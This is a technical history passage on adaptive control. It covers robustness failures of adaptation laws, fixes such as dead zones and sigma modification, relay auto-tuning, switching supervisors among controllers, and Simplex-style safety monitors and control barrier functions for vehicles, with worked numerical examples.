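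It was less clear at first how small a disturbance could be and still matter in practice. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), the conference version of the work by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic pointed out errors in the simulations, and the corrected runs of 1983 used disturbances of 0.5 and 3. The corrected paper still maintained that any persistent disturbance, however small, would eventually cause instability. That is true of the equations, but whether it matters to an engineer depends on the size of the disturbance. With a constant disturbance of three millionths, the formula above gives a time to failure of about 25 million years.

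### The conclusion and the replies

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that without some remedy, existing adaptive algorithms could not be "considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". They found similar behaviour in sampled-data designs, including the self-tuning regulator. Adding a simple filter to the plant's output left the basic problem unchanged, and adding one to the error only moved the dangerous frequency lower.

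One reply was that the examples depended on particular choices. Nguyen notes that a different starting gain or command frequency can make the sine-wave example stable. A designer can keep commands away from 16.1 radians per second, but Rohrs and colleagues had already pointed out that the designer cannot choose the disturbances.

Another reply relied on persistent excitation, which the constant commands in the drift runs did not provide. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes a 1986 result by Narendra and Annaswamy that all signals stay bounded if the excitation is large enough relative to the largest disturbance. The required ratio depends on the reference model. This answers the objection in principle, but the designer has to know how large the disturbance can be and accept a plant that is always moving.

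The excitation must also be at the right frequencies. The command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t is varied enough for two parameters, and the loop still failed. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, worked out which signals are safe when adaptation is slow. For one parameter and a periodic signal φ, the condition is

sum over all frequencies of |φ(ω)|² × Re H(jω) > 0

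Here |φ(ω)|² is the signal's energy at the frequency ω, and H describes how the tracking error responds to a wrong parameter. The real part of H, Re H, is positive where the response lags by less than 90 degrees and negative where it lags by between 90 and 270 degrees. Slow adaptation is therefore stable if enough of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where the lag is less than 90 degrees. At the starting settings in the example, the lag passes 90 degrees at about 4.1 radians per second.

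The criterion replaced the earlier proofs' much stricter requirement that the real part of H be positive at every frequency, which hidden dynamics easily violate. But the result holds only close to a well-behaved solution, and it assumes that the loop is stable before adaptation begins.

### Changing the adaptation law

The drift resembles wind-up, in which an integrator keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove. Engineers devised several changes to the adaptation law to stop the drift. In the table, θ is any one parameter, φ is the signal that multiplies it, and the original law is dθ/dt = −γeφ.

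| Repair | New law | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No change in θ while e is between −E and E | A bound on the disturbance, to set E |
| Sigma modification | dθ/dt = −γ(eφ + σθ) | The leak rate σ, and preferably a guess at the right θ |
| Projection | θ stops at a limit if the law would push it further out | Limits that include good settings and exclude unstable ones |
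| Normalisation | dθ/dt = −γeφ/(1 + r² + y²) | For unmodelled dynamics, a bound on how slowly they die away |
| Slow adaptation | The original law with a small γ | The frequencies at which the model is reliable |

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance alone could have caused it. In the Lyapunov proof for the motor, a disturbance v can make V rise only while the error is smaller than v/3. If the designer knows an upper bound on v, setting E to a third of that bound stops adaptation wherever V might rise. The parameters then stay bounded, and the error ends up roughly within the dead zone.

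In the run with a constant disturbance of 3, a dead zone of 0.5 would stop the gain at 2.5, but one narrower than about 0.09 would let it reach 17. A dead zone that is too wide is safe but leaves errors that the controller could have corrected, even when there is no disturbance. Researchers are still developing the method. *Robust adaptive control*, a book on a new version called deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, illustrates it with wing rock, an unwanted rolling motion of aircraft.

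Sigma modification, which Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed in 1984, adds a leak that pulls each parameter back towards zero. With σ = 0.1, the gain in the same run would again stop at 2.5, where the leak balances the upward push. The leak keeps the parameters bounded even if the designer doesn't know how large the disturbance can be, at least when the rest of the model is right. If the hidden factor is present, the designer also has to choose σ large enough to keep the gain out of the unstable range.

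Even when the motor has no disturbance or hidden factor, the leak pulls the parameters away from their ideal values. If they start at those values and the command stays at 1, a leak with σ = 0.1 makes both drift to about 0.25, and the output settles at 0.975. The motor then responds to changes more slowly than it would with no feedback. A leak towards a good initial guess θ₀, using σ(θ − θ₀), reduces this harm, but the designer has to supply the guess. Narendra and Annaswamy's e-modification of 1987 makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so it fades when tracking is good.

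Projection keeps the settings within chosen limits. If k may not exceed 10, the drift stops at 10 and the loop stays stable, provided that 10 is safe for the real plant. The designer needs some knowledge of the hidden factor to be sure of that. If b is also uncertain, a limit that is safe for every possible plant is the same limit a fixed robust controller has to stay within, so a cautious choice gives up much of the freedom that adaptation was supposed to provide.

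Normalisation keeps large signals from speeding up adaptation. The MIT rule, for example, was stable on the real motor only while γr² stayed below about 4. Dividing the rule by 1 + r² replaces γr² with γr²/(1 + r²), which is less than γ. Adaptation is then stable for constant commands of any size, as long as γ is below about 4.

To protect against unmodelled dynamics more generally, designers divide by 1 + m instead, where m is a fading record of past signals:

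dm/dt = −δm + u² + y²

The record must fade more slowly than the hidden dynamics, so that it still reflects any large signal that is still affecting them. The hidden factor in the motor dies away like e^(−15t), so δ must be less than 30. Normalisation alone does not prevent drift, and designers usually combine it with one of the other repairs.

A small γ doesn't prevent drift either. Cutting γ from 1 to 0.01 would delay the failure in the constant-disturbance run from 13 minutes to 22 hours. When the criterion of Kokotovic and colleagues holds, slow adaptation does keep small parameter errors from growing. They suggested filtering out the frequencies at which the response lags too much, which again requires the designer to know roughly what they are.

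The repairs that stop drift usually give up the original guarantee that the tracking error would tend to zero. They keep the signals bounded but leave an error whose size depends on the disturbance and the designer's choices. According to *A Historical Perspective*, guarantees against unmodelled dynamics are considerably harder to obtain than guarantees against bounded disturbances.

In Nguyen's example of this trade-off, a standard adaptive controller with very fast adaptation became unstable when a delay of only 0.002 seconds entered the loop. A modified law tolerated delays of up to 0.28 seconds, but the output settled at 1.5 instead of the reference model's 1. Nguyen also found that sigma and e modification could stabilise the Rohrs example if their leak terms were large enough, though a designer would have to find suitable values by trial and error.

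### Bursting

When disturbances push the parameters around during quiet operation, the loop may fail briefly and then recover. Engineers call this bursting. *A Historical Perspective* explains it with a first-order plant, and a version with numbers is

y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 0.5u(t), with u(t) = −θ₁y(t) + θ₂r

If the command r is 1, the output stays at 1 for any parameters on the line θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.2. The best feedback is θ₁ = 1.8, which removes any deviation in one step. But small disturbances can move the parameters along this line without visible loss of accuracy. At θ₁ = 3.8, each deviation returns at the next sample with the same size and the opposite sign. Above 3.8, deviations grow and the output starts to oscillate.

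The oscillation supplies information that was missing during quiet operation, and the algorithm uses it to correct the parameters. The oscillation then dies out, and the drift can begin again. An engineer who arrives after a burst may therefore find a well-tuned controller and no obvious fault.

Self-tuners that discount old data are especially prone to bursting. Suppose that at every sample the algorithm reduces the weight of all earlier data by 1 per cent. After 1,000 samples with no new information, the variance it calculates for its estimates will be about 23,000 times larger. The algorithm then gives the next disturbance far too much weight and may change the parameters abruptly. The designer can stop the estimation when the data carry too little information, which requires choosing a threshold, or add a test signal, which disturbs the product.

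### Tuning on request

Continuous adaptation also had difficulties in factories. Hägglund (2026), in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, recalls that changes in load misled the algorithms and that friction in valves and pumps caused oscillations and poor tuning. A Swedish manufacturer, NAF Controls, wanted to keep its PID controllers, the standard industrial controllers, which respond to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Adaptive techniques could still tune them.

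A user typically starts the tuning by pushing a button. According to *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, the tuner then disturbs the process, evaluates the response and calculates new settings, much as an experienced engineer would. The relay method of Karl Johan Åström and Tore Hägglund makes this simple. During the test, a relay replaces the controller and applies a fixed push in one direction when the output is below its target and in the other when it is above.

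Most processes then oscillate at about the frequency where their response lags by half a cycle. As Åström and Hägglund, in *A New Auto-tuning Design*, explain, one such experiment reveals both the period of the oscillation and the critical gain, at which an ordinary loop would be on the verge of instability. If the push has size h and the output swings with amplitude A, the critical gain is approximately

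4h/(πA)

On the real motor, a push of 1 volt either way would produce an oscillation of about 0.075 at 16 radians per second, which gives a critical gain of 17. The tuner finds this limit, which is missing from the designer's first-order model, without knowing b or the hidden factor. A traditional rule for the simplest controller then sets the gain to half the critical value, or 8.5. The MH-96 autopilot also looked for the critical gain, but it tried to hold its gain there throughout the flight. The relay tuner needs only a few cycles, limits their size through the choice of h, and leaves the controller with a safety margin.

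The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes a test of an auto-tuner on a distillation column whose temperature controller had been oscillating. Operators switched to manual control at 11:15, which stopped the oscillation but let the temperature drift. At 14:00 someone pressed the tuning button. Without further help, the tuner finished at 20:00 and returned the loop to automatic control, with good results.

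Tuning on request avoids much of what went wrong in the Rohrs runs. The test supplies its own excitation at the frequency that matters most for stability, and the parameters cannot drift afterwards because they are fixed. A person chooses a time when the process can tolerate a disturbance. However, the controller does not adjust to changes in the plant until someone requests another test.

Some products also used tuning to build gain schedules and to initialise adaptive algorithms, as Hägglund and Åström (1991) describe in *Industrial Adaptive Controllers Based on Frequency Response Techniques*. Åström describes one such controller that ordinary process operators could use, because the tuner supplied all the initial parameters. Its model of the process had only two parameters, so normal operation could usually provide enough information to estimate them.

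Some companies sold continuously adaptive controllers. *A Historical Perspective* lists Novatune, from the Swedish firm ASEA, and later products such as BrainWave. But in a 2019 overview of the process industries, the IEEE Control Systems Society reported that PID control still dominated. It considered model-predictive control the most successful advanced method. This method uses a model to plan a series of actions and replans as new measurements arrive.

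A survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2018) had similar results. The figures show the percentage of respondents who rated each method's impact on industry as high, and the percentage who rated it as low or none.

| Method | High now | Low or none now | High in future | Low or none in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91 | 0 | 78 | 6 |
| Model-predictive control | 62 | 11 | 85 | 2 |
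| Robust control | 26 | 35 | 42 | 23 |
| Adaptive control | 18 | 38 | 44 | 17 |

The respondents were members of IFAC's own industry committee, who gave their impressions of current impact and a best guess for five years ahead (IFAC, 2019). The survey therefore measures informed opinion, not how many adaptive controllers were running. It may also understate the influence of adaptive methods, since respondents could well have counted a PID controller with a relay tuner as PID control rather than adaptive control.

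## Supervisors that are algorithms: choosing among several controllers, 1985 to 2010

When a controller is tuned on request, a person decides when it may learn from the plant. When a controller adapts continuously, that decision has to be made at every sample, and in the 1980s engineers began writing programs to make it. Isermann and Lachmann (1985), in *Parameter-adaptive control with configuration aids and supervision functions*, put a supervision level above an adaptive controller to intervene when the conditions for stability and convergence no longer held. They reported considerably better control of an air-conditioning pilot plant.

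### When an adaptive controller may learn

An adaptive controller should learn only from changes that it caused. Suppose the reactor's controller closes the cooling valve slightly just as colder raw material arrives. The temperature falls, and an estimate based only on the valve position and the temperature will indicate that closing the valve cools the reactor. A controller that used this estimate would close the valve when the reactor was too hot.

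*Supervision of adaptive control algorithms* (Hägglund and Åström, 2000) describes functions that restrict when a controller adapts, some of which were already in commercial controllers. One function allows adaptation only when the commands vary enough. Others block adaptation during the first phase of the response to a load disturbance, while a signal is saturated, and while a nonlinearity, such as a sticking valve, makes the loop oscillate.

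Engineers call the logic surrounding a control algorithm a safety net. *An Architecture for Expert System Based Feedback Control* (Årzén, 1988) reports that this logic is often much larger than the algorithm it protects, and that engineers design it mainly from intuition, experience and simulation. *Expert Control* (Åström, Anton and Årzén, 1986) proposed moving this logic into an expert system, a program that applies stored rules taken from specialists. In *Auto-tuning, Adaptation, and Expert Control* (1985), the expert system also coordinates automatic tuning, adaptation, fault diagnosis and gain scheduling.

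Årzén's version ran as separate programs on one computer. Numerical algorithms closed the inner loop and had priority. They sent the expert system a message only when something significant happened. In a prototype that sampled once a second, the expert system took two or three seconds to reply. This arrangement is close to Sheridan's scheme for human supervision, with rules in place of the person.

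Erik Ydstie's group at Carnegie Mellon University used a second adaptive model as the supervisor. The group wanted an alternative to the dead zone that did not require knowing the size of the disturbances. In *Supervised Adaptive Predictive Control Using Dual Models* (Dozal-Mejorada, Thakker and Ydstie, 2007), two models predict the plant's output. The supervisor's model learns at every sample but does not directly affect the plant. The controller's model learns only while its squared error is at least a set multiple of the supervisor's. If constant learning doesn't produce better predictions, the remaining error is presumably disturbance, and learning from it would not improve the controller.

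Dozal-Mejorada and colleagues tested the method on a pilot-scale heat exchanger. Without supervision, the adaptive controller burst after about 1,100 seconds and again after 2,600. With supervision, it ran for 3,000 seconds without a burst. The supervisor's parameters drifted, with no visible effect on the temperature. They show one run of each kind, at different temperatures. The results are encouraging but are little evidence of how the method would perform over months of operation.

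### Searching without a model

A higher loop can also try out controllers until one works, as Ashby's homeostat did. Mårtensson (1985), in *The order of any stabilizing regulator is sufficient a priori information for adaptive stabilization*, proved that if some fixed controller with a known number of internal variables would stabilise the plant, a search algorithm that knows only this number can stabilise it too. The algorithm doesn't need to know the sign of the plant's gain or the plant's order, and the plant's zeros don't have to be stable. It sweeps through the possible settings, passing arbitrarily close to every one, and the sweep stops as the output dies away. A modified version also searches over the number of internal variables.

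The theorem guarantees that the output will eventually reach zero, but it doesn't limit how large the output may become first. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a search of this type on the plant dx/dt = x − u, and the output rose from 1 to a peak of 300,000. Persistent sensor noise can also keep the search moving for ever, because the search advances at a rate equal to the square of the measured output. A constant disturbance kept raising the gain in the Rohrs runs in much the same way.

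Fu and Barmish proposed trying a finite list of controllers in order. Their supervisor keeps a controller while the output's recent energy shrinks by a set ratio, and otherwise moves to the next. This guarantees exponential decay, but the designer must know a maximum order for the plant and bounds on its parameters. The proof also excludes arbitrarily fast hidden dynamics. Because the order is fixed, the supervisor can't use data that might help it judge controllers further down the list. Hespanha, in *Control Using Logic & Switching*, considers this kind of search ineffective when there are many controllers.

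### A supervisor that compares predictions

Stephen Morse, at Yale, developed a supervisor that chooses the controller whose plant model has recently made the best predictions. *Supervisory control of families of linear set-point controllers Part I. Exact matching* (Morse, 1996) described how this supervisor makes a plant's output follow a constant command, and a second part (Morse, 1997) covered robustness.

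The designer chooses candidate plants that together cover the uncertainty, and designs a controller for each. For the motor, the candidates might be b = 1, 2 and 4. An estimator for each candidate uses the actual voltage and speed to predict what that candidate would do. The estimators all run continuously, although only one controller is connected, so the supervisor can assess a candidate without trying its controller. The estimators can often share most of the calculation. For the motor, passing the voltage through 1/(s + 1) once and multiplying the result by 1, 2 and 4 gives all three predictions.

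Let e_p be the difference between candidate p's prediction and the measured output. The supervisor calculates a monitoring signal for each candidate by summing its past squared errors, with less weight on older ones:

μ_p(t) = ∫ exp(−2λ(t − τ)) e_p(τ)² dτ, with the integral running from 0 to t

The designer chooses λ, which sets how quickly the supervisor discounts old prediction errors. Without discounting, a candidate that had predicted well for a year would still have the lowest total error long after the plant had changed.

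The last part is the switching rule. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, use a margin h. The supervisor keeps the controller for candidate q until

(1 + h) × (smallest μ_p) ≤ μ_q

and then connects the controller for the candidate with the smallest signal.

### A wrong switch and a recovery

The plant from the dual-control example makes the arithmetic easy:

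y(t+1) = y(t) + bu(t) + disturbance

The target output is zero, and the candidate values of b are 1, 2 and 3. The true value is 3. The controller for each candidate is u = −y/b, which would bring the output to zero in one step if that value of b were correct. At each step the supervisor halves every monitoring signal and adds the new squared error. With h = 1, it switches to another candidate when that candidate's signal is at most half the signal of the one in use.

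The output starts at 2, all three signals start at 1, and the controller for b = 2 is connected. A disturbance of 2 arrives in the first step, and none follow.

| Step | Controller in use | Action u | New output | Squared errors for b = 1, 2, 3 | Monitoring signals for b = 1, 2, 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 2 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 0.50, 1.50, 4.50 | Switch to b = 1 |
| 2 | b = 1 | −1 | −2 | 4, 1, 0 | 4.25, 1.75, 2.25 | Switch to b = 2 |
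| 3 | b = 2 | 1 | 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 6.13, 1.88, 1.13 | Stay |
| 4 | b = 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0 | 4.06, 1.19, 0.56 | Switch to b = 3 |
| 5 | b = 3 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.11, 0.03, 0 | 2.14, 0.62, 0.28 | Stay |

The disturbance happens to produce exactly the output that the candidate b = 1 predicted, so the supervisor connects the worst of the three controllers. On the real plant, this controller doubles the output and reverses its sign at every step. The candidate b = 1 predicted an output of 0, so the first doubling gives that candidate a large prediction error, and the supervisor disconnects its controller after one step. The controller for b = 2 is imperfect but stable, and it controls the plant until the evidence for b = 3 is strong enough.

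### Why the supervisor waits

A rule with no margin would have reached b = 3 one step sooner. The margin is there to stop the supervisor from switching rapidly back and forth when two monitoring signals are nearly equal and keep crossing. Such switching can make a plant unstable even when every controller involved is good.

Suppose a plant's state is two numbers, p and q. Under the first controller, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0. Under the second, the next q is 2p and the next p is 0. Either controller on its own brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But alternating between them at every step, starting with the second, turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8).

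Keeping each controller for at least two steps would prevent this. Morse's original supervisor used such a minimum, called a dwell time. But the supervisor must then keep a bad controller for that long too. With a dwell time of three steps, the output in the worked example would have gone from 1 to −2, 4 and −8 before the supervisor could disconnect the controller for b = 1. Hespanha and colleagues point out that a nonlinear plant could even diverge to infinity before the dwell time ended.

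A margin allows a quick exit but still limits how often the supervisor switches on average. When there are bounded disturbances but no unmodelled dynamics, the average time between switches is, in the long run, at least

log(1 + h) / (2λm)

where m is the number of candidates. If old squared errors lose half their weight in a time H, this equals H log₂(1 + h)/m. With the settings in the example it comes to a third of a step, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee an average of five steps, the designer could lengthen H to 15 steps, but the supervisor would then take longer to notice a change in the plant. With H at one step, the supervisor would have to wait until another candidate's signal was 32,768 times smaller. A large bank of candidates makes the choice harder, since 18 candidates would need an H of 90 steps.

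### What the proofs guarantee

In the worked example, each controller sets its own candidate's prediction to zero, so the new output has the same size as the prediction error of the candidate in use. The supervisor can therefore control the plant without finding the true b, as long as it keeps that error small.

The general proof is similar. If one candidate is close to the real plant, its errors are small. The switching rule keeps the total squared error of the candidates in use to at most about m(1 + h) times that of the best candidate. Each controller stabilises its own candidate, so small errors mean small signals throughout the loop, provided that the switching itself does not destabilise it.

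*Multiple model adaptive control, part 2* (Hespanha, Liberzon and colleagues) gives the results for a finite bank of controllers and a linear plant with one input and one output.

| What the plant contains | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| An exact match to one candidate, no disturbances | Switching stops, and the output converges exponentially to its target |
| The same, with bounded noise and disturbances | All signals stay bounded, though switching may continue |
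| Unmodelled dynamics as well | All signals stay bounded if the unmodelled dynamics are small enough, and how small depends on the starting state |

The designer does not need to know the bounds on the noise and disturbances, which is an advantage over the dead zone. The last result is weaker because unmodelled dynamics add to the prediction errors in proportion to the signals in the loop, and those signals grow with the errors. The proof works only if this feedback does not amplify itself, and the feedback gain includes the factor m(1 + h). The guaranteed tolerance therefore shrinks as the bank grows, so adding candidates to cover the uncertainty more finely may not help. Hespanha and colleagues attribute this limit to the available methods of proof, and a real system may tolerate more.

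All of these guarantees require some candidate to be close enough to the real plant. The supervisor ranks the candidates but doesn't test whether the best one is good enough. Suppose the true b in the worked example were 7. The candidate b = 3 would predict best at every step, so the supervisor would never disconnect that candidate's controller once it was connected. That controller would multiply the output by −1.33 at every step.

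### Switching, tuning and blending

A continuous adaptation law moves its estimate gradually downhill on the current squared error, which can take it in the wrong direction. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, give the example of an output equal to (p + z)², where z is a measured signal and p is unknown. If p is 2 and z is 1, the output is 9, but an estimate of −2 predicts 1. Moving downhill from there leads away from 2 and towards −4, which also predicts 9. A supervisor that compared accumulated errors for estimates across the whole range could jump straight to 2 once z had taken a few different values.

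Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by treating p and p² as separate unknowns, which makes the equations linear. But the range then includes fictitious plants, some of which no linear controller could stabilise, and the estimate may pass through them.

Switching also lets designers use controllers designed by any method, including ones that nobody knows how to tune continuously. Hespanha and colleagues simulated a flexible robot arm with an unknown load of up to 0.1 kilograms and a strain gauge at an unknown position between 40 and 60 centimetres along it. No finite set of equations expresses the arm's behaviour explicitly in terms of these two unknowns, but the designers could calculate a model for each point on a grid of values. With a bank of 18 standard controllers, the arm followed its commands while both unknowns changed. However, some banks need a separate simulation for each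 candidate, and in those cases Hespanha and colleagues advise using a simpler robust controller if one performs acceptably.

The switching supervisor belongs to a wider family of methods, called multiple-model adaptive control, that compare several plant models. Some versions switch to the model closest to the plant and then tune continuously. Others calculate how probable each model is and blend the controllers' actions in proportion. Blending avoids sudden jumps, but averaging two good controllers can produce a bad one. For example, if an unstable plant is equally likely to need a push to the left or an equal push to the right, the blended actions cancel and the plant gets no push.

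### Judging controllers without a plant model

In unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao developed in the 1990s, the supervisor checks each controller to see whether the recorded data already rule it out. The method does not use candidate plants.

To judge a controller that is not connected, the supervisor works out what command would have made that controller produce the recorded actions. Suppose the real motor is running under a controller with a gain of 5 and a command of 1, at a steady speed of 0.909 and a voltage of 0.4545. A controller with a gain of 20 would have applied the same voltage if the command had been 0.932. The recorded speed is 98 per cent of that command but only 91 per cent of the actual one, so the data make a gain of 20 look better than 5.

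On the real motor, a gain of 20 is unstable, and the instability occurs near 17 radians per second. The steady data contain nothing near that frequency, so the supervisor cannot use them to rule out this gain. If it connects the controller with this gain, the growing oscillation will provide the data needed to reject it.

*Evaluation of identifier based and non-identifier based adaptive supervisory control* (Baldi, Ioannou and Mosca, 2010) compared two unfalsified schemes with two that use plant models. The unfalsified schemes require only that some controller in the bank stabilises the plant, and they settle on a final controller in finite time. The model-based schemes typically performed better in simulation when their assumptions about the plant held.

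### Connecting a destabilising controller

Brian Anderson, who co-wrote *Multiple model adaptive control, part 2*, warned that a supervisor may temporarily connect a controller that makes the plant unstable. The theorems allow this because they guarantee only that the signals stay bounded, and the bound may be far beyond what the equipment can withstand.

Hespanha and colleagues suggest switching only when the new controller is sure to be stable, using the Vinnicombe metric, which measures how differently two plants behave under feedback. A controller that stabilises one plant with some margin also stabilises every plant within a distance set by that margin. Such a supervisor would tend to move in small steps. On the real motor, it might go from a gain of 5 to 14 before any move to 20. At 14 the loop is still stable, but an oscillation takes more than a second to halve, a clear sign that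 the gain should go no higher. The drawback is that the supervisor adapts more slowly when the plant really has changed a lot.

Another approach is to accept some switches to the wrong controller but limit how long each lasts. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, let any adaptive algorithm choose the controller and add a supervisor that can only bar controllers. After each trial period, the supervisor checks whether a measure of the plant's inputs and outputs, in which older data count less, has shrunk by a set ratio, apart from an allowance for disturbances. If not, it bars the controller. Once it has barred every controller, it readmits them all with a longer trial period and a larger allowance. The method needs neither a plant model nor a bound on the disturbances, but at least one controller on the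 list must stabilise the plant.

Rosa and colleagues tested this on one of the Rohrs runs, with a command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t. They divided the range from −50 to 50 into steps of 2 for each of the two adaptive parameters, which gave about 2,500 controllers. With the original adaptation law alone, the system became unstable within 500 seconds. With the overlay, the parameters still drifted and the output began to grow, but after two disqualifications the system switched to a stable controller and kept it for the rest of the 2,000-second simulation. Projection could also have prevented the instability if the designer had known where to set the parameter limits.

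A short trial period may disqualify a good controller before it has had time to settle the plant, but a long one leaves a bad controller connected. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that if the output grows quickly and disqualification takes too long, the system may be stable in theory but useless in practice.

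## Safety monitors with a backup controller, 1995 to 2026

The stability overlay that Rosa and colleagues tested bars a controller only after it has measurably performed badly, which would be too late for a vehicle heading towards a wall. The Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, intervenes earlier, while a simple backup controller can still keep the plant safe. A runtime monitor is an automatic supervisor that overrides a controller just before the plant breaks a safety limit. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

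Simplex began as a way to change factory software safely. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory whose researchers had found a better process that needed only small changes to the control programs. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production. Running the software on three computers that vote would not have helped. If engineers upgraded one computer, the other two would outvote it and the improvement would have no effect. If they upgraded two and the new program had a bug, the system would accept the faulty output because two of the three computers agreed on it.

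Simplex lets the new program run the plant alone while a trusted older one is ready to take over. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced a pendulum upright. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it was running and add any bugs they liked. The bugs could not make the balancing worse than the trusted controller's. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

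### When the monitor has to act

The monitor must identify which states the backup controller can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the plant within those limits from then on. If a car is one metre from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed, its state is admissible because it has not yet hit the wall, but not recoverable because it cannot stop in time.

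Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and deceleration a, the vehicle stops within v²/(2a). The designer believes that a is 8 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 25 metres. The monitor can leave the main controller alone until the wall is 25 metres away, and then it must switch to the backup. In practice it has to act slightly earlier. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to predict where the main controller's proposed action will put the vehicle by the next check.

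There is seldom a formula for the recoverable states of something as complicated as an aircraft. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state. It accepts the main controller's action only if the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, such as rest or steady circling flight. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that these predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. They also describe a version that does not require a verified backup controller. If that controller fails to find a new safe path, the plant follows the last path that passed the check.

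The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it released the brakes as soon as the vehicle was recoverable again, the main controller might accelerate, and the monitor would soon have to brake again. This repeated switching, called chatter, wears out actuators. A latched monitor keeps the backup controller active until a separate condition holds. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, the main controller regains control once the system is safe and stable.

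None of these checks depends on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore replace it with a far more complicated one without verifying the monitor again, which is the main attraction of the approach.

### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A safety filter changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, with d as the distance to the wall,

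h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. In its simplest form, the filter's condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. The designer chooses the positive number α. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease does too, so the margin can never become negative. Among the actions that satisfy this condition and that the actuators can deliver, the filter picks the u that minimises

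(u − u_proposed)²

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged.

Let u be the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The margin then changes at the rate −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With a = 8, α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
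|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | +8 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 |

If a driver holds a steady speed, the vehicle begins to brake gently when the wall is 45 metres away. Raising α to 4 would delay braking until the wall is 30 metres away and make it more sudden.

The distance d alone would not work as h, because it changes at the rate −v, which does not contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If an obstacle suddenly appeared 20 metres ahead, the formula would require braking of 10, but the brakes can deliver only 8. For plants with linear equations, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for finding where a solution always exists.

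Engineers disagree about which method gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters of this kind eliminate the chatter caused by a hard switch. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters and prefers Simplex for small computers that must respond in real time. It also argues that any safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

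### A monitor with the wrong braking figure

Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It needs 400/8, or 50 metres, to stop. The Simplex monitor still uses 8 metres per second squared, so it doesn't brake until the wall is 25 metres away. The vehicle hits the wall at about 14 metres per second, with half its kinetic energy left. The barrier filter starts braking at 45 metres, so the vehicle hits the wall more slowly, at about 10 metres per second.

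The safety proof holds for the vehicle in the model. The monitor protects against a bad main controller, but it also relies on a model of the plant, which can be wrong in the same way. Engineers add a monitor because they cannot fully predict how the plant and its controller will behave together, so this reliance on a model is a serious weakness.

One remedy is to make the condition hold for every plant within stated bounds. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how the guarantee changes when the real equations differ from the model. In the robust version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter must satisfy the condition for every possible disturbance. If the range of disturbances is a box or similar flat-sided shape, the filter only needs to check its corners.

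If the vehicle's braking could be anywhere from 4 to 8, a robust monitor uses 4 and acts at 50 metres. The vehicle is then safe on a wet road, but on a dry road its permitted speed at any distance is 29 per cent lower than it needs to be. If the road might also be icy, with braking of only 1, the monitor has to act 200 metres away.

The other remedy is to estimate the braking figure while driving. Adaptation is more dangerous here than in ordinary tracking, where the error from an early mistake dies away, because the vehicle may hit the wall before the estimate improves. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) states that methods which separate learning from safety can violate the safety limits in this way.

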